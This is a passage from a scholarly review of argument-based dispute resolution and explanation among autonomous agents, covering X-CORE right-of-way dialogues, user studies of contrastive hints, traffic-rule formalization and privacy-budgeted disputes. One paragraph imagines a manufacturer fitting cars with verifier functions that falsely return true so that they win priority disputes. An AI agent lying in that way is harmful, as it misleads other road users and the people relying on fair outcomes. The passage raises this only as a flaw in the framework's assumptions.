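Both arguments attack the motion, and the argument from task also attacks the argument from rank, so R = {(a, μ), (b, μ), (b, a)}. The paper's two agents are q₁, which has rank 2 and is tasked, and q₂, which has rank 4 and is not. Argument a is therefore true only of q₂, and b only of q₁. If q₁ asks for right of way, the dispute runs as follows:

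1. q₁ states μ.
2. q₂ looks for a true argument that attacks μ. Argument b is false of q₂, so it states a: it outranks q₁.
3. q₁ states b, which attacks a: it is tasked and q₂ is not.
4. q₂ would need an attack on b. The culture contains none, so q₂ reroutes.

If q₂ asks instead, q₁ answers with b. Agent q₂ still has the higher rank, but a does not attack b, so q₂ gives way after two moves.

Both verifier functions compare the two agents, so neither argument can be true of both agents, and the problem of the two ambulances does not arise. But if the agents have equal rank and both are tasked, both arguments are false for each of them. Neither can then object, and whichever asks first goes first. Raymond and colleagues expect every agent to be able to tell unequivocally whether it has right of way, which is possible only if the rules give one agent priority over the other in every pair that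 can meet.

The programs in Busy Barracks choose at random among their true arguments. Belle once lost a seat she had reserved by choosing the wrong argument, but here random choice does no harm. Suppose that every rule attacks the motion, that the rules form a complete ranking in which the higher of any two attacks the lower, and that no rule is ever true of both agents. The agent with the highest-ranking true argument can then use it to answer anything its adversary says, and no true argument attacks it. That agent wins whichever true arguments the two sides choose. Belle lost her seat because, in the shared rules, neither a reservation nor an illness attacked the other.

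### Explanations taken from the transcript

X-CORE builds its explanations after the dispute, from the record of moves. An explanation of a completed dialogue D is any subset of its moves that contains the winning move. An explanation is plain if the winner made all the moves in it, and contrastive if the loser made at least one. An n-reason explanation contains exactly n moves. The dispute that q₁ opened has the transcript μ, a, b, where b is the winning move, so it has four explanations.

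| Moves | Kind | In words |
|---|---|---|
| {b} | plain, 1-reason | q₁ is tasked and q₂ is not |
| {μ, b} | plain, 2-reason | q₁ claims right of way, and q₁ is tasked and q₂ is not |
| {a, b} | contrastive, 2-reason | q₂ outranks q₁, but q₁ is tasked and q₂ is not |
| {μ, a, b} | contrastive, 3-reason | the whole exchange |

The hints in Busy Barracks were contrastive explanations with two reasons, such as {a, b}. For q₂, {a, b} is the most useful of the four because it states the higher rank and then the rule that defeated it. The count n is the number of moves, so {μ, b} has two "reasons" although one is only a request.

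Raymond and colleagues take the terms minimal, maximal, compact and verbose from Fan and Toni, but the distinctions largely disappear in X-CORE. An X-CORE explanation only has to include the winning move, so the minimal and compact explanations are always that move alone, and the maximal and verbose explanations are always the whole transcript. Fan and Toni's explanations cannot be reduced this far. Under their definition, {b} would not count as an explanation of μ because it does not contain μ.

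The looser definition also permits some poor explanations. In a long dispute, a contrastive explanation could pair the winning move with an objection from several turns earlier that the move does not address. A designer can avoid this by always using the loser's last argument, which the winning move attacks.

The explanation also depends on which agent opens the dispute. When q₂ does, the transcript is μ, b, and the only contrastive explanation is that q₂ claimed right of way but q₁ is tasked and q₂ is not. This leaves out rank, although an officer who outranks the winner would probably want it mentioned. If the other agent has no true objection, the transcript contains only the motion, and no contrastive explanation exists. Raymond's doctoral thesis, *Explanations for Autonomous Agents* (2022), concludes that designers of such systems should consider how explanations are used as well as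 how they are generated.

### A reason that attacks its own claim

q₁ won the dispute it opened, in which it stated μ and b. But b attacks μ, because every rule in the culture attacks the motion. q₁'s moves are therefore not conflict-free, so they are not admissible and cannot be an explanation in Fan and Toni's sense.

Evaluating the graph as a whole gives a worse result. All three arguments stay in the graph because each is true of somebody, and the graph has the same shape as the one in which Cadence's illness counted against Cadence's own claim. Its grounded extension is {b}. The dialogue gives q₁ right of way, but q₁'s claim to it is rejected in the graph, and μ has no admissible explanation.

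The same happens in every culture with a complete ranking of this kind, because the highest-ranking true argument attacks the motion and has no true attacker. A program that evaluated only the graph would therefore reject every claim, except where no rule applied to either agent.

The verifier functions prevent the problem in the dialogue. Agent q₂ cannot use the arrow from b to μ because b is false of q₂, and q₁ has no reason to attack its own claim.

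As in the bus example, the remedy is to keep only the attacks between adversaries, so the graph must label each argument with the agent that states it. If q₁ asks, the only attacks are from q₂'s rank on q₁'s claim and from q₁'s task on q₂'s rank. The grounded extension contains q₁'s claim and q₁'s task, which together are now an admissible explanation of the claim. If q₂ asks, q₁'s task attacks both q₂'s claim and q₂'s rank, so q₂'s claim fails. Both results match the dialogue. In 2021, Raymond and colleagues built this separation into the culture itself by giving each side its own copy of every argument.

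The missing labels also limit what agents can say. X-CORE lets designers choose the version of the game in which a player may state several arguments at once, as long as they are conflict-free. Since b attacks μ, agent q₁ may not open with "I have right of way, because I am tasked and you are not", which is how most people would put it. It has to claim right of way without giving the reason and wait for an objection.

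### A culture that both sides share

X-CORE has no result for a dispute between agents with different cultures, which agents that cross borders will face. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design*, consider a self-driving car that complies with British law and that its designers want to sell in the United States. They give each rule two numbers, one for the country and one that runs from 4 for a mandatory rule down to 1 for a permission.

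The British rule against turning at a red light has importance 4, and the American rule permitting some turns at a red light has importance 1. If the designer ranks rules by importance, the British ban prevails, and the car waits at red lights where it could have turned. If the designer ranks them by country, the American permission prevails. The two countries' rules on which side of the road to drive on are both mandatory, so ranking by importance cannot decide between them, and the target country's rule has to prevail.

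Yu and colleagues leave the choice of ranking to the designer, who may want the fewest changes to the car, full compliance with one country's law, or the most cautious combination of both. Each choice is reasonable for a single car, but two cars whose designers chose differently would disagree about which attacks succeed, and the driver of one could not understand the other's explanation from their own rulebook.

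### Facts about the other agent

An agent has to know both agents' ranks to check the argument from rank. In Busy Barracks this was easy because the screen displayed every agent's properties. On the bus, Cadence cannot check "I am more ill than Belle" without knowing how ill Belle is. In their 2021 paper, Raymond and colleagues list two important assumptions behind X-CORE, that each agent has complete information about the other and that a dialogue can go on until one of them runs out of arguments.

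In the first paper, an argument is "demonstrably true" if an agent's own check returns true given what that agent knows, and the agent may be mistaken. The definitions do not specify what happens if two agents check the same argument and get different answers. For example, an ambulance with a broken siren may sincerely claim priority over a driver who sees only a white van.

The rules of the game also don't stop an agent from lying. A manufacturer could fit its cars with a verifier function that always returns true for the strongest rule in the culture, and the cars would win nearly every dispute. The 2021 paper assumes that agents obey the law and do not lie, although they will contest every right of way. That is plausible for claims about a rank that everyone can see, but less so for claims about an urgent errand that nobody else can check.

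Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, tested right-of-way rules that had the facts supplied to them. Their program applies the highest-priority rule that fits the situation:

| Priority | Rule for the car that is running the program |
|---|---|
| 0 | It has right of way at the junction. |
| 1 | It does not if its traffic light is red. |
| 1 | It does not if there are no lights and another road user is approaching from the right, within 5 seconds or 10 metres. |
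| 2 | It does not if an emergency vehicle is approaching, within 10 seconds or 20 metres. |
| 3 | It does if it is already on the junction. |

These rules, together with others about lanes and nearby objects, feed a safety check on a neural network that does the ordinary driving. When the risk is too high, a slower planner takes over. The researchers simulated 160 encounters in which another vehicle, either an ordinary car or an ambulance, ran a red light. The network alone hit that vehicle 48 times, and the combined system hit it 5 times, but the combined system also ran into trees or fences 7 times, which the network alone never did. A newer network with no rules attached had 8 collisions with the other vehicle and none with the surroundings, so most of the benefit was possible without explicit rules. The program got the identity of emergency vehicles from the simulator, so the test does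 not show how the system would do if it had to recognise an ambulance itself.

Janssen and colleagues' program also reasons for one car at a time. Suppose two cars running it approach a junction without lights from opposite directions, and one wants to turn left across the other's path. Neither is on the other's right, so each applies the default and concludes that it has right of way. Their estimates of collision risk might still make them brake, but the right-of-way rules don't determine which should go. A dialogue over a shared graph always has one winner, though the winner sometimes depends on which agent asked.

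### Rules that a program can check

A verifier function has to return an answer after a finite computation. Comparing two ranks is trivial, but much of the law uses vaguer terms. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to translate twenty traffic rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions, into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. One prompt made the model identify who must do what and under which conditions, then describe the traffic scene, before writing the code. With this prompt, the model got 15 rules right. With prompts that gave worked examples instead, it got 12 right from the original wording and 11 from a simplified English version.

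GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and a newer model would presumably make fewer mistakes of logic, but no translator can recover a threshold that the law does not contain. For a safe distance, the model wrote a condition called safe_distance without defining it in metres. Another vague rule allows drivers to cross the line only in exceptional cases. Somebody has to choose the missing thresholds, as Janssen and colleagues did when they decided that an ambulance counts from 20 metres away. An argument such as "I am keeping a safe distance" cannot have a verifier function until someone makes that choice, which may decide who wins a dispute.

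Zin and colleagues also report that the generated rules often captured exceptions but did not consistently establish which of the conflicting norms takes precedence. The arrows of a culture show that precedence, and a person would probably still have to draw them.

Researchers had been writing traffic law in formal languages for years before X-CORE. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, covers a formalization of German motorway rules in metric temporal logic, which can express deadlines and durations, and a later extension to right of way at urban junctions. It also covers work on a machine-readable highway code and on computer-checkable proofs about traffic rules. Raymond and colleagues considered one such project, by Rizaldi and Althoff, rigorous but too closely tied to a particular set of rules. A formal traffic rule is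 for testing whether one car is driving lawfully, while a culture is for settling disputes between two agents that may both be obeying the law.

### Who draws the arrows

What a culture can justify depends on its arrows, and agents cannot challenge an arrow in the dialogue. Raymond and colleagues (2021) assume that the agents share a definition of fairness, and they take no position on whether it is correct. Their culture for simulated speedboats ranks thirteen reasons for priority. An emergency on board, such as a fire, defeats every other reason except a very important passenger, so a boat carrying a prime minister has priority over a boat that is on fire. The crew of the burning boat would still receive a contrastive explanation that met every requirement of the definition.

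In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, define a "rulebook" as a set of rules in order of priority, with some pairs left unranked. Each rule measures how badly a possible course of action breaks it, such as how long the car exceeds the speed limit, whereas a verifier function can only return yes or no. The researchers write that, ideally, national regulation based on public debate would set the priorities between conflicting rules, and developers would then rank the remaining pairs until the order was complete.

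The choices left to developers can matter a good deal. In one example, a car can pass an obstacle closely without leaving its lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. If the rulebook does not rank clearance against lane keeping, a developer decides how close the car comes to the obstacle. In another, the rulebook gives more weight to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault than to avoiding collisions that others cause. The car then hits an object in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. A manufacturer worried about liability has an interest in that ranking regardless of whom it protects, which is a good reason to settle it in public.

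Censi and colleagues also prove that three kinds of change never reverse a preference the rulebook already implies: ranking a pair that had no order, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule anywhere else may overturn earlier decisions. X-CORE has the advantage that designers can add arguments one at a time, but here too, a new argument with an arrow to an existing one can change the winner of disputes that seemed settled.

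It is easier to forget an arrow. Thirteen reasons form 78 pairs, and the speedboat culture has no arrow for 15 of them. For example, it does not rank a vessel's category, from civilian up to military, against its cargo. Suppose a coastguard boat with no cargo meets a civilian boat carrying medical supplies, and they are otherwise alike. Under the rules of X-CORE, whichever boat asks for priority must give way. Raymond and colleagues may have left some of these pairs unranked on purpose. A designer who added a fourteenth reason would have to compare it with the other thirteen, and each missing arrow could make the result depend on which boat asked.

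## Whether the explanations help people

A contrastive explanation can meet the formal definition and still not help the person who receives it. To test whether theirs helped, Raymond and colleagues had people play Busy Barracks, the game they had built on X-CORE, with and without hints.

### The game and its players

The player's officer and the eight programmed agents each have their own goal to reach on the grid. On each turn the player chooses to move or wait, and then everyone moves at once. The player starts with 50 units of fuel and loses one for every turn, one for every ten seconds and five for every collision. The score is the fuel left at the end. A player who takes 20 turns and 40 seconds and collides once finishes with 50 − 20 − 4 − 5 = 21 units.

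Two agents collide if they enter the same square on the same turn or swap squares. The screen shows each agent's route and properties, and a printed sheet gives the rules of priority. Four of the eight programmed agents have right of way over the player. The programmed agents always follow the rules correctly, staying on course when they have right of way and rerouting when they don't. A player who wrongly stays on course may therefore hit the other agent, and if the player wrongly gives way, both make a needless detour.

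Raymond and colleagues wrote three rulesets. The easy one has the two rules about rank and task, the medium one has four rules about four properties, and the hard one has nine rules about six properties. The map and the agents' behaviour stayed the same, so a player who was equally quick and accurate with all three rulesets would have earned the same score with each.

The researchers recruited 35 students and staff at their university, aged 20 to 39. They gave 11 the easy ruleset, 12 the medium one and 12 the hard one, without mentioning that other versions existed. Each person played two rounds under the same rules, one with hints and one without, and the researchers alternated which came first. The hints were X-CORE's two-reason contrastive explanations. Both rounds displayed every fact the player needed, so the hints added only the reasoning. The players filled in a questionnaire after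 each round, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

### More rules, more benefit

For each player, the researchers subtracted the score without hints from the score with them, then compared these gains across the three levels. The gains differed (H = 11.63, p = 0.003). H is the statistic of a test for differences among several groups, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the level had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. The table gives the p-values for the gain in score and for the corresponding changes in collisions, perceived challenge and time.

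| Effect of hints on | All three levels | Easy against hard | Medium against hard | Easy against medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.015 | 0.147 |
| Collisions | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.346 |
| Perceived challenge | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| Time taken | 0.16 | 0.04 | not reported | not reported |

Hints did more at the hard level than at the easy or medium level to raise scores, prevent collisions and make the game feel less challenging. The easy and medium levels did not differ significantly on any measure. When every easy-level player is paired with every hard-level player, the hard-level player gained more from the hints in about 120 of the 132 pairs.

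The result on time is weak. Raymond and colleagues count it as support for their hypothesis that hints save more time under complex rules, but the three levels of complexity did not differ significantly overall, and only the comparison of easy with hard had a p-value below 0.05.

Players scored better without hints at the easy level (p = 0.03) but better with them at the hard level (p = 0.019). A likely reason for the easy-level result is that ten seconds of reading uses as much fuel as a move, and someone with only two rules to remember can work out the answer about as fast as they can read it. Raymond and colleagues did not test this.

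The interview answers were consistent with the scores. Six of the 11 easy-level players did not find the hints useful. At the medium level, four of the 12 players did not find them useful, while five used them to confirm an answer they had already worked out. Nine of the 12 hard-level players found the hints very useful and relied mainly on them to decide what to do.

### A hint that nearly gives the answer

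If the screen reads "it outranks you, but you are tasked and it is not", the winning reason comes last and favours the player, so the player can keep going without looking at the rules. Raymond and colleagues did not include a round that showed only a verdict, such as "keep going", so it is unclear whether players benefited from the reasons or only from the answer.

The game does not show whether players understood the rules better either. Testing that would mean removing the hints and checking whether players who had used them then made fewer mistakes. About half the players played a round with hints and then one without. Raymond and colleagues found that the order of the rounds had no effect on the questionnaire answers, but they do not report its effect on the scores.

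The researchers also did not measure trust, or how players felt about having to give way. Every player was in the wrong against four agents, but giving way meant only a short detour. One of the researchers' own questions was whether players agreed with what the agents did, which is close to asking whether they accepted losing. They pooled it with other questions, such as how often players consulted the rules, and did not report the answers separately.

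There are also statistical reasons for caution. The sample was small, with 35 people from one university split into three groups of 11 or 12. Raymond and colleagues report 27 significance tests and mention no correction for multiple tests. With that many tests at the 0.05 level, one or two would come out significant by chance alone. The strictest common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0019. At that threshold, the differences between easy and hard in score and perceived challenge remain significant, and the difference in collisions is borderline.

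The finding that hints hurt easy-level players does not pass. It also comes from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and a two-sided test would roughly double its p-value to 0.06. The most secure result is that hints helped more with nine rules than with two. But each level used only one ruleset, so something other than their number, such as their wording, may have made the nine rules hard to apply.

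### Explanations that people can question

A hint in Busy Barracks is a single message that the player cannot reply to. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents a method in which people can question and rebut a program's arguments for its decision. The dialogue ends when the person has no further question or objection. The person's last move is "understand" rather than "agree", because the aim is for people to grasp the program's reasons even if they reject them.

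In the experiment, 97 people recruited online read about Roomie, a new household robot that would not connect to the internet. Its app reported a connection, and a light flashed beside its internet port. One group received a single explanation, which a program had computed from assumptions about what they already knew. The other group could choose follow-up questions and stop whenever they liked. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about the fault and rated their satisfaction.

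| Group | People | Correct answers out of 4 | Satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The dialogue group averaged 2.60 correct answers and 3.57 for satisfaction, both significantly higher than the group that read a single explanation. But each question had four options, so someone who guessed every time would average one correct answer. The single-explanation group did far worse than that, which suggests that something had misled them. Readers could infer from the story that the flashing light meant the port was in use, which was one of the wrong options. The right answer, a low battery, presumably came out only in the dialogue, so people who could ask questions received more facts. A written list of the same facts might have served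 them as well. The split within the dialogue group is even weaker evidence, because people chose how many questions to ask, and the more careful ones probably asked more.

Neither experiment both kept the facts the same and tested understanding. Raymond and colleagues did only the first, and Vasileiou and colleagues did only the second.

Two members of that team also measured trust. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, had 143 people discuss with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue suited a company event. In each round, participants rated their trust in the assistant's argument and picked one of five counterarguments to send back. They could stop early, but 99 reached the third and last round. Tang and colleagues report that trust rose as the dialogue went on. The dialogue may not have caused the rise, because no comparison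 group read the same arguments without it. The assistant's arguments also varied in strength, and people may have found the later ones better.

### Six medical students

The way a program asks both sides of a dispute for their reasons can matter. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) describes a dialogue game in which medical experts agree on a diagnosis. Participants can ask a colleague to explain, justify or clarify a statement, but there is no move for "I disagree", so anyone who objects has to ask for a reason or give one. The record of these exchanges is meant to serve later as the explanation for a patient or doctor.

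Six final-year medical students in Barcelona tried the game in groups of three, with 30 minutes to reach a diagnosis and advice for a patient with a thyroid disorder. The researchers wanted to find design problems early, so they interviewed the students and did not compare the game with anything else. The students thought the game would be useful in practice and said they had learned from one another. One said that doctors may hesitate to ask a colleague for a justification because it can seem rude, and that the request feels less personal when the program provides it. Half of the students still found the word "justify" too aggressive and preferred "explain", and three wanted a way to agree in part.

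No conflict arose in either group. The students were pooling what they knew about a patient and had nothing to compete for, so their approval is little evidence about disputes over resources. The researchers did not show the record to any patient or doctor, so its value as an explanation is untested.

### The same reasons as text, chart or map

Busy Barracks presented its hints as short sentences. It could also have drawn the attack graph behind them on the screen, which might have changed the results. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared text and diagrams in a study of 204 people. A language model wrote reasons for the answers to logic puzzles and pattern puzzles, and the same content appeared either as organised text or as an argument map, a diagram that links each statement to the ones supporting or opposing it. Participants answered each question, saw the reasons and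 could then change their answer. In 5 of the 15 questions, the reasons supported a wrong answer.

On the logic puzzles, people with the map followed the model's wrong answers about 14 percentage points less often than people with the text. The whole benefit came from the hard questions, where the difference was 20 points. But on the pattern puzzles, people with the map corrected the model's mistakes 23 points less often, probably because the boxes and arrows had no visible connection to the pictures.

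Right-of-way rules resemble the logic puzzles more than the pictures. On those puzzles, as in Busy Barracks, the aid helped only when the problem was hard, although Wang and colleagues' direct test of whether difficulty changed the effect was not quite significant (p = 0.068).

The two studies differ on whether people like the explanations that help them. In Busy Barracks, the players who gained most from the hints also praised them most. Wang and colleagues found that people preferred the format that helped them less. People rated the map less satisfying and less usable than text on the logic puzzles, where it helped them, and more satisfying and helpful on the pattern puzzles, where it hindered them.

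Wang and colleagues also tested how people respond to a bad explanation. Busy Barracks could not test this because its hints were always right, so the hard-level players were sensible to rely on them. Someone with the same habit would be misled by a car whose faulty verifier function identifies it as an ambulance.

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, studied the content of explanations separately from their format. Each explanation listed factors, such as difficulty swallowing, behind a computer's estimate of a patient's cancer risk, and gave a percentage for each. These explanations were not arguments. One method, SHAP, averages a factor's effect over many combinations of the others. A simpler method, Occlusion-1, resets one factor at a time to a healthy value and records how far the estimate changes. The team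 presented SHAP as a chart, and Occlusion-1 as a chart or as text, to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

Both the public and the students thought they understood the simple method, when it was explained in text, better than SHAP. Members of the public rated their understanding at 6.55 out of 10 for the text and 5.62 for the SHAP chart. When both methods were shown as charts, the simple one had no reliable advantage in reported understanding, so the text format probably accounts for much of the preference. Results on trust were mixed. The public trusted the simple text more than SHAP, while the students trusted the simple chart more.

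The participants also had to pick the correct description of what the percentages meant from four options. They did no better with one method than with the other, and members of the public did about as well as they would have by guessing. This is a reason to doubt that Busy Barracks players who call a hint clear could say why they had to give way.

### People who contest the result

In *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?*, Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) studied people who could dispute a decision, which players of Busy Barracks could not do. Their program divides tasks among team members who would each prefer to leave the work to someone else. It uses the burden of each task on each person to simulate a negotiation in which the members take turns proposing divisions and rejecting each other's proposals. It then recommends a division that everyone in the simulation would accept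 because holding out longer would leave them worse off.

A member who thinks this unfair can name an alternative. The program answers with the relevant part of the simulated negotiation, revealing as little as it can about how burdensome the tasks are for the others. Similarly, on the bus, Belle could ask "why not me?" and be told only as much about Cadence's health as she needs to understand the answer.

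In studies with people in three task-allocation scenarios, most participants thought the program's divisions were fair, and those who questioned them found the explanations easy to understand and convincing. Of the experiments covered here, these studies come closest to testing whether a loser accepts the result. However, the program needs everyone's costs, and its reasons come from a simulated negotiation instead of a shared ranking. Zahedi and colleagues also found, in computer simulations, that explanations often grow longer when people underestimate their colleagues' costs. Belle would presumably need a longer explanation if she didn't know how ill Cadence was.

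A person can also find an explanation convincing and still refuse to give way. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) measured compliance as well as approval in two online experiments. These tested fifteen strategies that a cleaning robot or home assistant might use when its goals conflict with a person's. The strategies came from psychology, not argumentation frameworks, but researchers could measure compliance in Busy Barracks too. They could compare how often players without right of way push through after reading the reasons with how often they do so after a bare "give way".

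## Disputes between agents that keep information private, 2016 to 2022

Agents in Busy Barracks revealed no private information by arguing. In the bus example, however, Cadence can use her illness to argue for the seat only by telling Belle about it in front of the other passengers, and she may decide that the seat is not worth it. A dispute procedure needs some way to represent that reluctance, and the simplest is to let each agent mark certain facts as secret.

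### Secrets that no agent will disclose

Gao, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Argumentation-Based Multi-Agent Decision Making with Privacy Preserved*, studied agents that make a joint decision while keeping some information private. In their example, Alice and Bob want to spend the day together. Alice would rather see a ballet, and Bob would rather watch football. Alice worries that Bob's ex-wife will be at the ballet and does not want Bob to know she is worried. But Caroline, the daughter of Bob and his ex-wife, has told Alice that she and her mother went hiking today. Alice also worries about the weather for the football, but the forecast is sunny. Bob has forgotten whether Alice likes watching sport and does not want her to know he forgot, but he remembers that she enjoyed a tennis match last week. He has also seen a post in which Caroline says she is in the ballet hall.

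Each agent divides its arguments into private and disclosable ones. Alice keeps her worry about the ex-wife private but can disclose the hiking trip. Gao and colleagues require every private argument to have a disclosable attacker in its owner's graph, and they bar other agents' arguments from attacking private arguments directly. The other agents can therefore help to settle a private worry without hearing it, by arguing about the disclosable argument that attacks it.

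Alice checks whether the ballet is possible by taking the compact explanation for going, in Fan and Toni's sense, and putting forward only the part she can disclose, the hiking trip. Bob replies with Caroline's post. Nobody can answer that, so Alice drops the ballet. She then puts forward the sunny forecast in support of football. Nobody objects, so she proposes the match. Bob runs the same kind of check, and they go to the football.

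Gao and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, and that any plan it produces is socially optimal, meaning that no other workable plan would suit everyone better. They also prove that private arguments have "perfect security", a notion from information theory, which means that a listener who hears everything the agent discloses is exactly as uncertain about the secret as before. Formally, H(M) = H(M | C), where M is the secret, C is everything the agent discloses and H measures uncertainty.

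The proof is weaker than the phrase suggests. It assumes that Bob considers infinitely many private worries possible and all equally likely, so each has probability zero both before and after Alice speaks. No probability distribution can be uniform over an infinite list, and Bob's list would be short anyway. If Alice defends a trip to the ballet by telling Bob where his ex-wife has gone, he will probably guess what is bothering her.

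The procedure can also reject a workable plan. Suppose Alice has an objection to an outing and an answer to that objection, and Bob knows something that defeats both. With the objection defeated, the outing is workable, but the procedure rejects it because it checks only whether Alice's answer is undefeated.

Alice and Bob are cooperating, whereas Belle and Cadence are competing for the seat. If Cadence marks her illness as private, she can never use it in the dispute, so Belle always wins because of her age. If Cadence marks it as disclosable, she will tell anybody who disputes the seat with her. Most people are somewhere in between, and would mention a bad knee to get a seat for an hour's ride but not for one stop.

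### Putting a price on disclosure

In *Arguing with Confidential Information*, Oren, Norman and Preece had already proposed that an agent should lose utility for the facts that become public during an argument. The agent also receives a set utility for winning, drawing or losing. In their example, a government wants to show that there are weapons of mass destruction at some location. Winning is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss nothing. The government has satellite evidence, but revealing it would deduct 100. It starts with news reports, which deduct nothing, and the other side denies them. It then mentions factories and chemicals, which deducts 30. The other side replies that the factories were making medicine because of sanctions, and the government answers that medicine was not their purpose, because smuggling exists. Revealing the smuggling deducts another 30.

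The government wins with a net gain of 20, which is 100 − 50 − 30. The 50 is for chemicals and medicine together, so the government lost 20 when its opponent mentioned medicine. Oren and colleagues admit this is somewhat counterintuitive. An agent of this kind may also choose to lose if winning would reveal too much.

In the 2021 paper that introduced Belle and Cadence, Raymond and colleagues also assigned each disclosure a privacy loss, but they set a fixed limit on the total loss instead of weighing it against the value of winning. They published the final version in 2022. Their agents start with no knowledge of each other, so at first no agent can check a comparison such as "I am older than you".

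### Hypotheses and verified facts

Their solution is to split each argument into a hypothesis and a verified fact, according to how much its speaker knows. A hypothesis is an argument that an agent puts forward before it knows the other side's data, such as "I may be older than you". An agent that states a hypothesis must also disclose its own data, so Belle has to add that she is 60. Without this requirement, the two passengers could exchange unsupported hypotheses indefinitely. A verified fact is an argument that an agent has checked against the other side's data. Once Cadence hears Belle's age, she can privately compare it with her own. If she is older, she may reply with the verified fact that she is.

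An *alteroceptive* culture contains hypotheses and verified facts for both sides. Raymond and colleagues coined the word from the Latin *alter* ("other") and "reception". They start from an ordinary culture and replace each reason x with four arguments, which are the proponent's and opponent's hypotheses, H(x, pr) and H(x, op), and their verified facts, F(x, pr) and F(x, op). A motion becomes two arguments, one for each side, because a request has nothing to verify. A culture with one motion and n reasons therefore grows to 4n + 2 arguments, or ten in the seat example.

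Let w be either side and w̄ its adversary. The expanded culture contains these attacks and no others:

| Attack | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H(x, w) on H(x, w̄) | Hypotheses about the same reason attack each other. |
| F(x, w) on F(x, w̄) | Verified facts about the same reason attack each other. |
| F(x, w) on H(x, w̄) | A verified fact attacks the other side's hypothesis about the same reason. |
| H(x, w) on H(y, w̄) and F(y, w̄), if x attacks y in the original culture | A hypothesis about a stronger reason attacks anything the other side says about a weaker one. |

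When Belle says that she may be older, Cadence cannot reply that she herself may be older, because Belle's hypothesis already attacks that reply. Cadence has to check whether she is older and say so if she is, or move on to a stronger reason such as her health. Either reply discloses something about her, and she can choose which one to give.

Every arrow in the new graph goes from one side's argument to the other's, so a winner's reason no longer attacks her own claim. Cadence's illness, for example, attacks only Belle's motion.

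The change gives the right result when a program evaluates the whole graph. Suppose Belle is 60, Cadence is 35, and Cadence is more seriously ill. With all the data known, F(age, Cadence) and F(health, Belle) are false and drop out of the graph. Nothing attacks F(health, Cadence), so it enters the grounded extension first. It attacks H(health, Belle), the only attacker of H(health, Cadence), so H(health, Cadence) enters next. These two arguments together defeat every argument Belle could make against Cadence's motion, so the motion enters in the third round.

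The extension also includes H(age, Cadence), the hypothesis that Cadence may be older, although she is 25 years younger. Belle's true statement that she is older would refute it, but Cadence's health hypothesis attacks that statement. An arrow in this graph can mean either that one statement refutes another or that one reason outranks another, and the semantics does not distinguish them. The winner is correct, but a program that took its explanation directly from the graph could tell Belle that Cadence may be older.

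### The seat dispute on a budget

Each argument in the expanded culture has a privacy cost τ, a whole number, and each agent has a privacy budget β. An agent may state an argument only if the total cost of everything it has said in the dialogue, including that argument, stays within its budget.

Suppose, using invented figures, that revealing one's age costs 4, revealing one's health costs 10, and each passenger has a budget of 8. Belle is again 60, and Cadence is 35 and more seriously ill.

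| Move | What it reveals | Cost | Speaker's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence: "I should have this seat." | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Belle: "I may be older than you. I am 60." | Belle's age | 4 | 4 |
| Cadence concedes. | nothing | 0 | 0 |

Cadence cannot truthfully say that she is older. She could say that she may be more ill, and Belle would have no reply, but that would use 10 units of her budget and she has only 8. She therefore gives up the seat, although that argument would have won it. If both passengers have a budget of 8, neither can mention their health, so the rule that illness outranks age has no effect and the older passenger gets the seat.

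With a budget of 10 units, Cadence can state her illness and win. But a larger budget does not always produce a fairer result. Suppose that Belle is both older and more seriously ill. With 8 units each, Belle states her age, Cadence has too few units to reply, and Belle rightly gets the seat. With 10 units each, Cadence can reply with her own illness. Belle's illness is worse, but she has already used 4 units to state her age and would need another 10 to state her illness, so she loses the seat. She could have won it by stating her illness first, which Cadence could not have answered.

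With 14 units each, the agents can state both facts, and the right passenger wins however they argue, unless the two passengers are exactly equally ill. In general, agents cannot work out the best order in advance because neither knows the other's data. Raymond and colleagues note that finding an optimal strategy in such games can be intractable, so they tried simple rules of thumb in simulations.

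### Losing for want of reasons or of budget

Under these rules, an agent may lose because it has no reply left. Raymond and colleagues describe this agent as convinced, and both sides then agree on the outcome. An agent may also lose because any reply it still has would reveal more private information than its limit allows. It then tolerates the result without agreeing with it, hence the "agree to disagree" in the paper's title.

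To distinguish the two cases, a program can check whether the loser still had a legal reply on the last turn, ignoring the budget. If so, the loser ran out of budget. This test is crude because every hypothesis passes its verifier function automatically. A healthy Cadence could also have said "I may be more ill than you", so the test would count her as unconvinced even if she knew she had no case. Having a reply that exceeded her budget does not prove that she deserved to win either, since Belle might be more ill still, so measuring unfairness requires a standard from outside the dialogue.

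### Objective and subjective unfairness

Raymond and colleagues give one that applies to any method of settling disputes, with or without arguments. Each agent a has a description d(a) that lists all its features, such as age and health. It discloses a partial description, in which some entries may read "unknown". The partial description that a discloses to b under a budget g is α(a, b, g), and the total cost of the disclosed features may not exceed g.

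With a as the proponent and b as the opponent, three functions each name a winner.

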